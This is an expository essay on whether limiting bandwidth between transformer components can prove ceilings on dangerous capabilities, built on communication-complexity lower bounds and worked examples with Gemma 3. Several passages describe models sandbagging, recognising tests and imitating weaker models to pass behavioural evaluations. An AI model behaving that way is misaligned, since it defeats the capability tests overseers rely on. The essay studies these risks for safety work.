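# Can Bandwidth Limits Between Model Components Rule Out Dangerous Long-Range Computations?

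## The proposal, and how information moves inside a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Nearly all the leading ones are transformers, in which many parts work on the same text and pass numbers to one another. The designer limits how much they can pass by fixing the size of each message before training starts. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what such limits make impossible. For certain tasks, its theorems give the minimum number of bits that two parties must exchange when each holds only part of the information, whatever method they use.

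Together these facts suggest a safety measure. Developers would divide an AI system into components, which may be blocks of text, layers, modules or whole models, and impose a bandwidth cap, so that only a few bits can pass between components in one step. They would then choose a dangerous ability that depends on combining information from several components, such as planning many steps ahead or working out that a test is under way, and prove that the combining takes more bits than the cap allows. If the proof holds, it establishes a capability ceiling, meaning that no training run can give the system that ability, because no setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produces it.

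For example, one component might have a record of which of eight doors are locked. Another receives the number of one door and must state whether it is locked, using only a single seven-bit message that the first component sent before the door was chosen. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of locked and unlocked doors but only 2⁷ = 128 possible messages, so at least two patterns must produce the same message. Those patterns differ at some door. If the question is about that door, the second component receives the same message and door number in both cases, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. This argument holds however the components work internally. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a general theory of testing on the same principle, that an agent must give the same answer to two inputs it cannot tell apart.

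A seven-bit message would only occasionally lead to a wrong answer, but a tighter cap causes more errors. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the average version of the bound: a summary of B bits carries, on average, at most B/N bits about each of N independent items. If coin tosses decide the eight locks and the message has four bits, an average of at least half a bit of uncertainty remains per door, so the answer is wrong at least 11% of the time. If the receiving component may send a message first, however, it can send the door's number in three bits and get the answer back in one. This exchange uses four bits in total and always gives the right answer, which a single seven-bit message cannot guarantee.

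Safety researchers have considered narrow channels before. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) described a "low-bandwidth Oracle", a question-answering AI that can choose only from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect are safe. That limit applies to the AI's output, whereas a limit between components applies inside the system and is meant to make some computations impossible, whatever answers the system may give. More broadly, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that impossibility results should be treated as design specifications because deployed AI needs computable guarantees as well as good test results.

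### Inside a transformer

Gemma 3 1B, a small model whose weights Google publishes, is a convenient example. Its dimensions come from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and from a worked appendix in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026).

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, here of 262,144 entries. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a list of 1,152 numbers, the token's hidden state. The hidden state then passes through 26 layers, each of which adds to it. Each layer has a feed-forward network, which works on each token's hidden state separately, and an attention part, which is the only place in the layer where information moves from one token to another.

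Attention works through heads, four per layer in Gemma 3 1B. Each head computes lists of 256 numbers from the hidden states: a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can reach. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values. The head passes on only this average, which is 256 numbers long whether it draws on ten earlier tokens or thirty thousand. (Gemma's heads share keys and values to save memory, which does not affect the principle.) The heads reach back only 512 tokens in 22 of the 26 layers and cover the whole input in the other four.

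In theorems about transformers, H is the number of heads, d the count of numbers each head passes on, p the bits per number, L the number of layers and n the length of the input. For Gemma 3 1B, H = 4, d = 256, p = 16 and L = 26, while n can reach 32,768. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) still describes the same kind of transformer, again with several short-range layers for every layer that covers the whole input.

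One run through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end, the model turns the last hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, selects one token and appends it to the text. The new token then enters the first layer to begin the next forward pass. The model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens at each layer, so it does not have to process those tokens again. The attention heads use this cache when they process each later token.

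But the cache carries information only upwards. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, whatever a token's hidden state contains at one layer is available to later tokens only at higher layers, and the top layer's output never enters the cache. Only the written token returns to the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that this matters for safety because any long enough chain of dependent steps must at some point pass through the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They add that people may still be unable to understand what is written there.

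### How wide the channels are

A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 can carry at most log₂ 262,144 = 18 bits. A hidden state in Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says Gemma's activations use 16 bits per number, so the hidden state has 18,432 bits, 1,024 times as many as the token.

Other writers calculate similar ratios for other models. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers. *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, puts the ratio at over 1,000, based on 16.6 bits per token. The same gap exists when models communicate with each other. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes agents that send each other hidden states instead of text, partly because text carries less information.

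These are nominal widths, and a trained model may use much less. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore counts "effective" bits per number when it compares hidden states with tokens. But a proof about all possible weights must use the nominal width, because it has to cover weights that use every bit. A channel of 18,432 bits can carry 1,024 tokens of text verbatim. If the sending component holds no more than that, counting bits cannot rule out anything, because the component could pass on everything it has.

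The 18-bit limit applies only to the route back to the first layer, which runs through the written token. Earlier text also passes information to later text through the cache, and Wang and colleagues describe attention across tokens as effectively full-bandwidth.

Bandwidth is also easy to confuse with depth, total computation and memory. Depth is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Total computation is the number of operations, whether or not they run in parallel. Memory is how much the system can store. A system can be high in one of these and low in another. For example, a forward pass over a long text involves a lot of computation but has low depth, because most of the work happens in parallel. It can also need a lot of memory. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the whole-input layers of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma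 4 model need 2.50 GiB of cache for a single request of 32,768 tokens. At 18 bits per token, the text itself would fit in 72 KiB, and everything in the cache is computed from that text and the model's weights.

Depth and bandwidth can also vary independently. Wang and colleagues propose latent feedback, which returns the last layer's hidden state to the first layer along with the written token. This sends far more information back to the first layer, yet each new token still takes one pass through the same number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth, which measures how long a chain of steps can run without passing through readable text, not how many bits move at each step. A bandwidth cap does not by itself limit depth, computation or memory.

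### A proof over all weights against a test of one model

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm is making an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments, typically based on capability tests. A footnote adds that an inability argument could in theory be based on an understanding of the system instead. A bandwidth proof would be an inability argument based on such an understanding.

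The proposal is attractive because testing has weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that inability makes a solid case for safety, but warns that a model with a misaligned goal would probably have an incentive to undermine the tests. It might fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so selectively, it would have to recognise a test, and current models are fairly good at that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. Because the study asked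 the models directly, it did not measure whether they think about the question unasked or act on the answer.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much this matters for a real safety argument. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about performance on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. The argument contained no proof that the model had not sandbagged. More broadly, the reviewers believe, based on experience in safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests of a black box cannot alone justify a high-stakes decision to deploy.

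Mahran proves a formal version of the complaint. An agent that draws fine distinctions can always group its inputs and behave as though it drew coarser ones, so a model at least as discerning as its examiner can imitate a weaker model undetected. But an agent cannot act on a distinction it does not draw. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's ability to tell inputs apart, but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates. The theorem assumes that nothing carries over from one test question to the next, and it concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence.

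A bandwidth proof relies on the fact that a system can't imitate a more capable one. A test result covers only one set of weights and the inputs that the testers tried, whereas a lower bound, the kind of theorem that communication complexity supplies, shows that the capped system fails on some input whatever weights training produces. The bound holds even if the model recognises the test, because the system has no hidden capability to conceal. A developer can also check structural measures before training begins, which Redwood Research considers an advantage over capability tests. Its own measure concerns depth, but a count of the bits passed between components has the same advantage.

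The drawback is that a theorem can be less relevant to the real danger than a capability test. "Some input" may be a single contrived case among billions, and the system may be right on all the inputs that anyone cares about. Capability tests have faults, but they can use a task that resembles the feared one. A theorem requires a task with an exact mathematical definition, and someone has to show that the real danger depends on that task.

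### The five premises

For a bandwidth cap to guarantee a ceiling on a dangerous capability, five things have to be true together.

1. The designer has counted and capped every path between the components. A cache is the obvious leak. Redwood Research imagines a forward pass that emits a few bits as output but also writes thousands into a cache, from which the next several thousand passes simply copy their results. Such a system might work exactly as if it had no cap.

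2. The dangerous capability requires a task that needs more bits than the cap allows. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe harms need planning and working memory, but they call it an open question whether the most serious ones require difficult reasoning at all. Even where they do, difficult reasoning need not mean heavy traffic between components.

3. A theorem shows this for the architecture at its real size. Many results about transformers are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and at most 32,768 tokens of input, and a ceiling has to hold at those numbers.

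4. The system cannot get the same result from stored knowledge, tolerated errors or more messages. In the corridor, the receiving component might already have the usual pattern of locks in its weights. An error rate of 11% might be good enough for the purpose. Or the components might exchange a second message, which brings the cost down to four bits.

5. The capped system stays useful enough that someone builds it. Commercial pressure points the other way: Wang and colleagues report that models with the wider return path matched or approached ordinary transformers that had trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens.

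The premises are in tension. A tighter cap makes it easier to find a task that exceeds it, but harder to keep the system useful. Widening the cap to one full hidden state of Gemma 3 1B avoids most of the loss of usefulness, but then counting bits no longer rules out any task for a component that holds 1,024 tokens or fewer.

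## How communication complexity proves that a task needs a certain number of bits

The proof in the eight-door example covered a single message. Components can also reply to each other, so a general proof has to cover every possible exchange between them. The standard model for such proofs comes from Yao's *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). Two people each know one number, and they take turns sending each other bits until they can work out some yes-or-no function of both numbers. The function's communication complexity is the number of bits they need with the best method on the hardest inputs. For example, one bit is enough to work out whether the sum of their numbers is odd, because the first person only has to tell the second whether the first number is odd.

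Most later authors call the two people Alice and Bob. In Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007), they agree on a method, called a protocol, before they see their inputs. They have unlimited computing power, and only the bits they send are counted. In one of the book's examples, Alice has a string of bits, Bob has a program, and they want to know whether Alice's string is all ones and Bob's program eventually stops when it runs on that string. No computer can decide in general whether programs stop, but computation isn't counted, so the communication complexity is only two bits. Alice uses one bit to say whether her string is all ones, and Bob uses the other to give the answer.

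Communication complexity does not limit how much each component computes, so a lower bound holds whatever the components' weights. For the same reason, a task with low communication complexity may still be hard to compute, even though a bandwidth cap will not block it.

### Equality needs n bits

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold an n-bit string and want to know whether their strings match. Alice can send her whole string and Bob can reply with one bit, for a total of n + 1 bits. Arora and Barak prove that any method that always gives the right answer needs nearly as many bits, and three-bit strings are enough to show why.

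There are eight such strings, from 000 to 111, so there are eight matched pairs in which Alice and Bob hold the same string. Suppose some protocol always gives the right answer after two bits. Two bits allow only four exchanges, so at least two of the eight matched pairs must produce the same exchange. Say these are the pairs in which both hold 010 and both hold 110, and in each case Alice sends 1 and Bob replies 0.

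Now Alice holds 010 and Bob holds 110. Alice's bit depends only on her own string, so she sends 1, as she would if both held 010. Bob receives the same bit as he would if both held 110, so he replies 0. Alice would also receive a 0 if both held 010. Both therefore wrongly conclude that the strings are equal.

The same reasoning works for any length and any number of turns. There are 2ⁿ matched pairs, but n − 1 bits allow only 2ⁿ⁻¹ different exchanges, so two matched pairs must share one. When Alice has the string from one of these pairs and Bob has the string from the other, each speaker has the same string and has seen the same bits as in a matched pair, so they send the same bit. The whole exchange is then the same as for the matched pairs, and Alice and Bob wrongly conclude that their strings match. The task therefore needs at least n bits.

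If both parties must know the answer at the end, they need one more bit. In the three-bit case, the eight matched pairs need eight different exchanges that end in "equal", and the protocol needs at least one more that ends in "different". Three bits allow only eight exchanges, so a ninth requires a fourth bit. Rao and Yehudayoff's textbook *Communication Complexity* gives n + 1 as the exact number of bits required, which is what Alice and Bob use if she sends her whole string and he replies with the answer.

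This method extends to other functions. A function can be written as a table with a row for each of Alice's possible inputs, a column for each of Bob's, and the correct answer in each cell. A bit from Alice splits the rows into two groups, and a bit from Bob splits the columns, so b bits divide the table into at most 2ᵇ blocks. The parties can stop only when all the cells in each block have the same answer. For equality, the "equal" cells lie along the diagonal, and any block that contains two of them also contains two "different" cells, so each diagonal cell needs its own block. Arora and Barak put the communication complexity of any function between log₂ χ and 16(log₂ χ)², where χ is the smallest number of single-answer blocks into which its table can be divided.

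### How the rules change the cost

Equality takes very few bits to check if Alice and Bob share random numbers and accept a small risk of error. They use the random numbers to pick a set of positions in the string, including each position with probability one half. Alice then uses one bit to tell Bob whether her string has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. If the strings are equal, Bob always gets the same result for his string. If they differ, he gets the opposite result with probability one half, because adding or removing any one position where the strings differ changes whether the results match.

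After t independent tests, unequal strings pass as equal with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Rao and Yehudayoff show that the tests use t + 1 bits in total, regardless of the length of the strings. For strings of a million bits, 21 bits bring the chance of error below one in a million, while a protocol that never errs needs 1,000,001 bits.

A developer could easily give two components of an AI system shared random numbers by storing the same ones in both. Because the stored numbers are fixed, some pairs of unequal strings would pass the test every time, so the n-bit bound would still hold for a system that has to be right on every pair. But those pairs would rarely come up by accident, so a cap that makes perfect comparison impossible may have almost no practical effect.

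Set disjointness still requires many bits of communication even with shared randomness. Alice and Bob each have a set of numbers between 1 and n and want to know whether the sets overlap, as when two people compare diaries to see whether they share a free day. Without randomness, they need at least n bits. The proof pairs each possible set for Alice with the set of all the numbers she lacks, which gives 2ⁿ pairs with no overlap. If two of these pairs produced the same exchange, swapping Bob's sets between them would produce that exchange too, as in the proof for equality. At least one of the two new pairs would overlap, and Alice and Bob would wrongly conclude that it didn't.

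Disjointness still requires at least some fixed fraction of n bits when the parties share randomness and are allowed a constant risk of error. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes *Data Streams* describe it as the canonical hard problem of communication complexity. The hard cases involve large sets, though. Rao and Yehudayoff describe a randomised protocol for sets with only s members each, which uses a number of bits proportional to s, however large n is. A lower bound based on disjointness is therefore relevant to a dangerous task only if the task requires comparing two large collections.

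The eight doors were an example of the index problem, in which Alice has a list of n bits and Bob wants to know the entry at one position. The number of bits they need to exchange depends on who can send messages. If only Alice can, she needs to send on the order of n bits, even with shared randomness. The proof in *Data Streams* gives rough numbers. If the list has about 300 bits or more and Alice's message is a tenth as long, Bob is wrong at least one time in eight on random lists and positions. If Bob can ask first, as in the four-bit exchange about the doors, 21 bits are enough for a list of a million bits.

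A designer relying on such a bound therefore has to know the order and direction of the messages as well as their size. In a language model, the order of the text matters because later tokens can use information from earlier ones, but not the other way round.

### Worst-case and average-case complexity

These bit counts are mostly worst-case figures, meaning the number of bits a protocol needs to handle every input. *Weak Composition Theorems for Randomized Communication* (Sawettamalya, 2026) uses the standard definition for protocols with randomness, which is the fewest bits that allow an answer with at most a one-in-three chance of error on each input. Average-case, or distributional, complexity is the fewest bits a protocol without randomness needs to keep its errors below a given share of the inputs drawn from a chosen probability distribution.

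A task can require much less communication on average than in the worst case. Deciding whether two 20-bit strings are equal takes 21 bits in the worst case. But if Alice and Bob each hold a random 20-bit string, they can always answer "different" without sending anything, and they will be wrong about once in a million times. The index problem with only Alice speaking remains hard on average when the list is random.

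Average-case bounds are also the main tool for proving bounds on randomised protocols. A randomised protocol amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. Suppose that, for some distribution of inputs, every deterministic protocol limited to a given number of bits errs more than 10% of the time. A randomised protocol with the same limit then also errs more than 10% of the time on average over that distribution, so it errs more than 10% of the time on at least one input. *Data Streams* credits this argument to a 1983 paper by Yao and notes that the converse is true: every function has some distribution of inputs that is as hard as its randomised worst case. That distribution may be very different from the inputs a deployed system receives, and how often real models succeed on ordinary inputs is an empirical question.

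Theorists usually treat all constant error rates below one half as equivalent. *Data Streams* explains why with a protocol that is right 51% of the time on every input. If Alice and Bob run it 10,000 times with fresh random numbers and take a majority vote, they will be right at least 90% of the time. The factor of 10,000 doesn't affect a theorem about how the number of bits grows with n, but it matters a great deal when the cap is a fixed number of bits. If 90% accuracy takes a million bits, it follows only that 51% accuracy takes at least 100.

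### Pointer chasing and the cost of a missing round

In pointer chasing, the number of rounds matters as well as the number of bits. A round is one message from one party to the other. Alice and Bob each have a table of n entries, all numbers from 1 to n. Alice looks up entry 1 in her table, Bob looks up the result in his, Alice looks up Bob's result in hers, and so on for k steps. If Alice's entry 1 is 4, Bob's entry 4 is 2, and Alice's entry 2 is 3, then the answer after three steps is 3. Bob doesn't know which entry to read until Alice sends him the 4.

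With k rounds, each party announces the number it has reached, which takes k log₂ n bits in total. For ten steps and tables with 2²⁰ (about a million) entries, that is 200 bits. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves that with one round fewer, any protocol without randomness needs at least n/8 bits, whatever the number of steps. In the example, such a protocol with nine rounds needs at least 131,072 bits, more than 650 times as many as with ten.

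Removing a round sharply increases the number of bits needed because each lookup depends on the one before. To skip a round, a party must send information about its table before it knows which entry will matter. If Alice and Bob only want to know whether the final number is odd, Bob can send one bit for each entry of his table in an early message, so that Alice can work out the tenth step herself. This takes nine rounds but over a million bits. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) studies a related version that counts how many table entries a single program reads. It proves that the obvious way to remove a round, merging two consecutive ones, also requires the fewest reads.

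Randomness reduces the penalty but does not remove it. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes an older protocol by Nisan and Wigderson in which the parties begin by sharing about 10n/k randomly chosen entries of each table. Whenever the chase reaches a shared entry, they can skip a round, and this is very likely to happen at least once over k steps. The protocol uses on the order of (n/k + k) log n bits. Mao and colleagues prove that any protocol with k − 1 rounds needs at least on the order of n/k + k bits, even if the tables are random and the parties need to be right only two-thirds of the time.

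*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) gives the best current lower bound. It shows that any randomised protocol with a suitably small constant error and at most k − 1 rounds must send Ω(n/k + k log(n/k)) bits. Ω means "at least some fixed fraction of", and the theorem does not specify the fraction. The bound covers every protocol up to a maximum number of rounds, which is what a system's design would normally fix, whereas some earlier bounds applied only to protocols with an exact number of rounds. The paper also shows that k-step pointer chasing takes Ω(k log(n/k)) bits even with unlimited rounds, so the simple step-by-step protocol is close to the best possible.

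Removing one round greatly increases the number of bits needed only when the chase is short compared with the tables. Once k exceeds about √n, or 1,000 steps for tables of a million entries, one round fewer makes little difference. A wide enough channel can also replace many rounds, because Alice can send her whole table, about 21 million bits in the example, and Bob can do the rest alone. *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity* (2026) gives another way to use fewer rounds when no number appears twice in a table. It takes on the order of √k rounds and nk log log n bits, which is fewer bits than sending a whole table when the chase is short and the tables are very large.

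### From two people to a cut through a machine

To apply these results to a machine, we cut it into two sides, each with some of the inputs. Suppose that at most B bits can cross the cut in each round, counting every connection in both directions, and that the machine runs for R rounds. Alice could simulate one side and Bob the other, telling each other only what crosses the cut, so they could reproduce the machine's answer with at most B × R bits. If the function's communication complexity exceeds B × R, no machine with that cut can compute it. Arora and Barak report that Yao invented communication complexity for this kind of argument, to find minimum running times for parallel computers by dividing their processors into two halves.

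For example, a cut that carries 18 bits per round, the width of one Gemma token, carries 18,000 bits in 1,000 rounds, which is too few to compare two 20,000-bit strings with certainty. With shared random numbers and a one-in-a-million risk of error, the comparison takes 21 bits and a few rounds. The inequality must therefore use the complexity for the rules the machine actually works under, including the errors it is allowed.

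The communication complexity must also be the one for the number of rounds available. In the ten-step pointer chase, a cut that carries 10,000 bits per round for nine rounds carries 90,000 in total, fewer than the 131,072 needed for an exact answer in nine rounds. With ten rounds, 20 bits per round is enough. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) applies this version of the inequality to networks of computers. A network that finds the answer in fewer than r rounds must send at least as many bits across the cut as a protocol with r − 1 rounds needs.

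In many machines, both sides send messages at the same time instead of taking turns. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, address this case for state-space models, which are an alternative to transformers and read text into a running state of fixed size. They treat L layers as L rounds of simultaneous messages and show that L + 1 alternating messages can replace them, so they can use the pointer-chasing bound of Mao and colleagues. They stress that their result concerns the worst case of one formal family of tasks. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, apply communication complexity to a single attention layer.

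A cut can also separate earlier from later parts of the input. *Data Streams* considers a program that reads its input once, from start to finish, with s bits of memory. Alice can run the program on the first half and send Bob the contents of its memory as a one-way message of s bits, and Bob can continue the run on the second half. If the first half is a list of n bits and the second half specifies which entry to output, the program therefore needs memory of order n. If the position comes first, the program only has to store it until it reaches that entry.

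### Limited wires on a chip

Engineers have worked with bounds of this kind since the late 1970s. In *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI*, Thompson (1979) studied chips that compute the discrete Fourier transform, which converts N measurements of a signal into N frequency components. Thompson proved that, for any chip design and any algorithm, A × T² must be greater than N²/16, where A is the chip's area and T is its running time.

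The argument is easiest to follow in Thompson's thesis, *A Complexity Theory for VLSI* (1980). Of all the cuts that divide a chip with half its inputs on each side, Thompson considers the one that severs the fewest wires, w. Each wire carries at most one bit per unit of time, so if I bits have to cross the cut, the computation time T is at least I/w. More wires would make the computation faster, but wires take up space, and Thompson proves that the chip's area A is at least w²/4. (The unit of area is a square just large enough for one small transistor or one crossing of two wires.) Multiplying the area by the square of the time cancels w, so A × T² ≥ I²/4.

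For example, if a million bits have to cross and the cut has 1,000 wires, the chip needs at least 1,000 units of time and 250,000 units of area. With 2,000 wires, the minimum time falls to 500 units, but the minimum area rises to a million. For both the Fourier transform and sorting, I grows as N log N. Thompson also designed small, slow chips and large, fast ones that come close to the limit, so the theorem describes a trade-off that designers face. The bound for the Fourier transform holds for the average running time over random inputs, but the bound for sorting covers only the worst case.

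Thompson's chip bound assumes that each input starts at a single place on the chip. If both sides had a copy of the data, fewer bits would need to cross between them. The assumption may not hold for an AI system, because two of its components may well have read the same text or learned the same facts in training.

The chip bound also sets only a minimum time for the calculation. A chip with a single wire across its middle can still compute the transform given enough time. A bandwidth cap can make a task impossible only if the design also limits the number of rounds.

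## What a single attention layer cannot compute

In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens once, through messages of a fixed size. Theorists have used these limits to prove that a single layer cannot perform some tasks, whatever its weights.

### From attention to messages

Suppose Alice holds the first half of a text and Bob the second half, and the layer's output is read at the last token, which both can see. Each head computes a weighted average of the tokens' values, where a token's weight is e raised to the power of its score. The head's output is therefore the sum of the weighted values divided by the sum of the weights.

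Alice and Bob can each work out their own part of both sums. For example, suppose the values are single numbers. Alice has two tokens, with weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2, so her part of the top is 1 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 and her part of the bottom is 1 + 3 = 4. Bob has one token with weight 4 and value 6, so his parts are 24 and 4. Alice sends 16 and 4, and Bob computes the head's output as (16 + 24)/(4 + 4) = 5.

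In a real head the values are lists of d numbers, so Alice sends d numbers for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom. At p bits per number, H heads take H(d + 1)p bits, however many tokens Alice has. Bob can then run the feed-forward network himself without adding to the total, because only communication counts. If a task needs more than H(d + 1)p bits from Alice, no choice of weights will let the layer do it. One layer of Gemma 3 1B has 4 heads with d = 256, so at 16 bits per number the message is 4 × 257 × 16 = 16,448 bits, slightly less than one hidden state.

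Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that Bob can get the head's output to p bits of precision if Alice rounds her numbers to 3p bits. A careful bound may therefore have to allow for a message about three times as long.

### Function composition

Peng and colleagues apply this method to function composition. The prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" If each list has n entries with n possible values, a single layer cannot answer every such question correctly when H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n. (Here n counts people, not tokens.)

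The proof has three players. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Even if we don't count the bits Grace uses to tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen, Faye has to write her message without knowing that the answer depends on Helen's profession. There are nⁿ possible lists of professions, so Faye needs n log₂ n bits to give each its own message. With fewer bits, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about someone whose profession differs between them. In a single attention layer, Faye's message is her part of the sums, which has H(d + 1)p bits.

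In the theorem, d is the size of one head's output, as in the paper's definitions. The theorem calls it the "embedding dimension", which usually means the width of the hidden state, but the paper uses D for that width. If a layer has 32 heads that each output 128 numbers of 16 bits each, its message is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, and the bound applies when there are at least 5,335 people. For one layer of Gemma 3 1B, the threshold is 1,552. If Faye's numbers need three times as many bits, the threshold for the 32-head layer rises to about 14,350.

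Just above the threshold, the theorem proves only a small minimum error rate. If the lists are random and the message is R bits too short, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n). For the 32-head layer, this minimum is 1.1% with 5,500 people and 16.8% with 10,000, and it can never exceed a third. Peng and colleagues also show that the three players could keep their error rate to about three times this minimum, so a better analysis of the same game could not raise the bound beyond that.

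The bound also weakens if the list of professions is predictable. With only 16 possible professions, each entry carries at most four bits, and the 32-head layer's message is long enough to hold the professions of 16,512 people.

Peng and colleagues point out that the first function hardly matters, because the proof doesn't limit Grace's help. The same proof covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. The layer computes that token's query from the token alone, before any information about Einstein reaches it. With two layers, the first can copy the name to the last token and the second can look up the birthplace. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) confirms that two layers are enough for function composition.

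### Pairs, triples and repeated patterns

Finding pairs of related tokens is easy for one layer. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task in which the tokens are whole numbers and the layer must mark each one that has a partner, where partners add up to a multiple of some number M. If M is 100, for example, 37 and 63 are partners. A single head that passes on three numbers can do this for inputs of any length, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of M. It places the numbers around a circle, like minutes on a clock face, so that a pair's attention score is highest when its sum is a multiple of M. Multiplying the scores by a large constant then puts almost all the weight on partners. When a token has no partner, the weight goes to a blank token that has the same top score.

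Finding triples that add up to a multiple of M is much harder. Sanford and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, one layer fails unless H × d × p is at least some fixed fraction of n/log log n, where n is the number of tokens. The proof uses set disjointness. The first token is 0, and Alice and Bob each fill in half of the remaining tokens. Alice writes i for each number i in her set, Bob writes M − i for each number i in his, and they put 1 everywhere else. The 0 and two other tokens then add up to a multiple of M exactly when the sets overlap.

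The theorem does not specify the fraction or how long the input must be, so it gives no threshold for a real layer. Two small layers can solve every input used in the proof by looking for pairs and then checking whether any were found. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that deeper models cannot solve the general task either. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) extends the one-layer bound to larger groups but still treats bounds for several layers as conjecture.

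It is also unclear how often language requires a search for arbitrary triples. Sanford and colleagues think it probably doesn't require one, because practical cases offer clues that narrow the search. For example, a subject, verb and object are usually close together, and one layer can find triples within a short stretch of text.

The induction heads task is closer to what language models do. The model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and reaches "Ada" again, the answer is "Lovelace". Sanford and colleagues (2024) prove that with one layer, H × d × p must grow in proportion to the input length. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads of fixed width and on the order of log n bits of precision. They also cite experiments in which two-layer transformers learned the task but one-layer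 transformers struggled.

The proof encodes the index problem as a text. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. The correct output is the bit after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants, so Alice's message has to carry information about her whole list.

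At Gemma 3 1B's maximum input length, Alice's list has 16,383 bits, which just fits into a single layer's 16,448-bit message, so the theorem doesn't rule out one layer succeeding on these inputs. If the entries can be any token in Gemma's vocabulary, each carries about 18 bits, and the same argument does rule out success for one layer on lists of 914 entries or more.

### Precision

Lowering p narrows the channel. Developers often do this anyway to save memory and computing time, and call it quantisation. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows that removing a single bit can make a possible task impossible.

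A layer with one head that passes on one number computes that number as a fraction. With p-bit numbers, the message therefore has p bits for the top of the fraction and p for the bottom. Comparing two m-bit strings takes m bits, so p must be at least m/2. One construction reaches this limit by using the top of the fraction to compare the first halves of the strings and the bottom to compare the second halves. With 8-bit numbers it can compare 15-bit strings, which no such layer can do with 7-bit numbers. The construction needs a special input layout and assumes that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second.

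Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained small one-layer models to compare strings, then lowered their precision. By their count, the message had ten times as many bits as each number. On 100-bit strings, the models averaged 94% accuracy with 8-bit numbers, although the message had only 80 bits. With 4-bit numbers, accuracy fell to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. On 15-bit strings, the 4-bit models averaged only 72%, although their 40-bit message was long enough in principle. Results varied widely between training runs. A layer can therefore be right on most test inputs while below the bound, or do badly while above it.

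Bit-counting arguments fail if precision is unlimited, because a single number could hold the whole text in its digits. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) instead limits the size of the feed-forward network that processes the layer's output. The proof needs some such limit because a large enough network could recover the text from that number and compute anything from it.

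The proof uses VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a family of functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. In function composition, each possible lookup table gives a different function from questions to answers, and together these functions produce every pattern on n − 1 questions. A narrow layer followed by a small network can't produce all of those patterns, however precise its numbers are.

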